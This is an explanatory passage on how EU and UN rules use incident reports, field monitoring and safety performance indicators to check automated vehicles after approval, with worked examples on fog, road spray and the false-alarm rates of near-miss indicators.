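Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events, such as a collision that injures someone, without delay. It has one month to report certain other events that it needs to remedy, including driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. It must also submit a yearly report showing that on-road performance is consistent with the pre-sale assessment. The UN rules also require reports of critical and significant events, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

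These reports can show that a test was too mild. If the approval tests and simulations predict one emergency manoeuvre per 1,000 hours of fog, a fleet that drives 3,000 hours in fog should record about three. If it records nine, the prediction is probably wrong, because the chance of nine or more would be about 0.4% if it were right. Perhaps the artificial fog was too thin, or the dummy was easier to detect than real pedestrians. The authority should then repeat the test at the severity measured on the road.

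Monitoring can also reveal a condition missing from the list. If many emergency manoeuvres happen on wet roads behind lorries when it is not raining, the likely cause is spray. An authority that had tested only falling rain would have to add spray to the list.

EU rules require an automated vehicle to record the reason, date, time, position and software version for an event such as an emergency manoeuvre, but not the visibility or rainfall. Investigators can look up the weather afterwards, but the nearest weather station may be many kilometres from a small fog bank. Having the vehicle save its own estimate of visibility and a few seconds of sensor data would help.

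The yearly figures can also hide a problem in fog, because the regulation calls for totals per hour or kilometre for each vehicle type. Manufacturers should report events and driving hours separately for each condition, much as NHTSA asked Tesla to separate its detection distances.

Waiting for crashes would take too long, so the European Commission is also studying safety performance indicators, some of which track near misses. Its October paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested indicators on SHRP2, a human driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In separating crashes from normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision had one of 0.832. The area under the curve is the chance that an indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better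 than guessing and 1 is perfect.

These are good results, but the indicators are not reliable alarms for single events. With an area under the ROC curve of about 0.88, a typical threshold might catch 80% of crashes and also flag 20% of normal driving. If one in 10,000 driving segments contained a crash, it would flag about 2,000 harmless segments. The indicators are more useful for comparing rates, such as checking whether short following distances become more common in fog after an update.

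Safety figures calculated from a vehicle's own sensor data can miss dangerous situations, especially in bad weather. If the vehicle fails to detect the car ahead, it records an empty road and a safe situation. Manufacturers can partly correct this by reanalysing the recordings. If the vehicle first detects a stationary car at 20 m, that car must already have been there when the vehicle was 60 m away, so the software can count the late detection as a near miss. An object that the vehicle never detects would still be missing from the figures.

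A proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to analyse every reportable event but not to carry out every corrective action they identify. This is reasonable, since some actions would achieve little, but the manufacturer should have to tell the authority why it rejected one. The European Commission's October proposals would go further by explicitly connecting findings from the road to corrective action and to a review of the approval, and by requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan could keep all vehicles with a faulty update out of fog until the manufacturer has corrected it.

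Under the EU rules, the authority that granted the approval must share the yearly reports with other authorities and the Commission. If one fleet's reports show a problem with spray, these bodies could add a spray test for every manufacturer.
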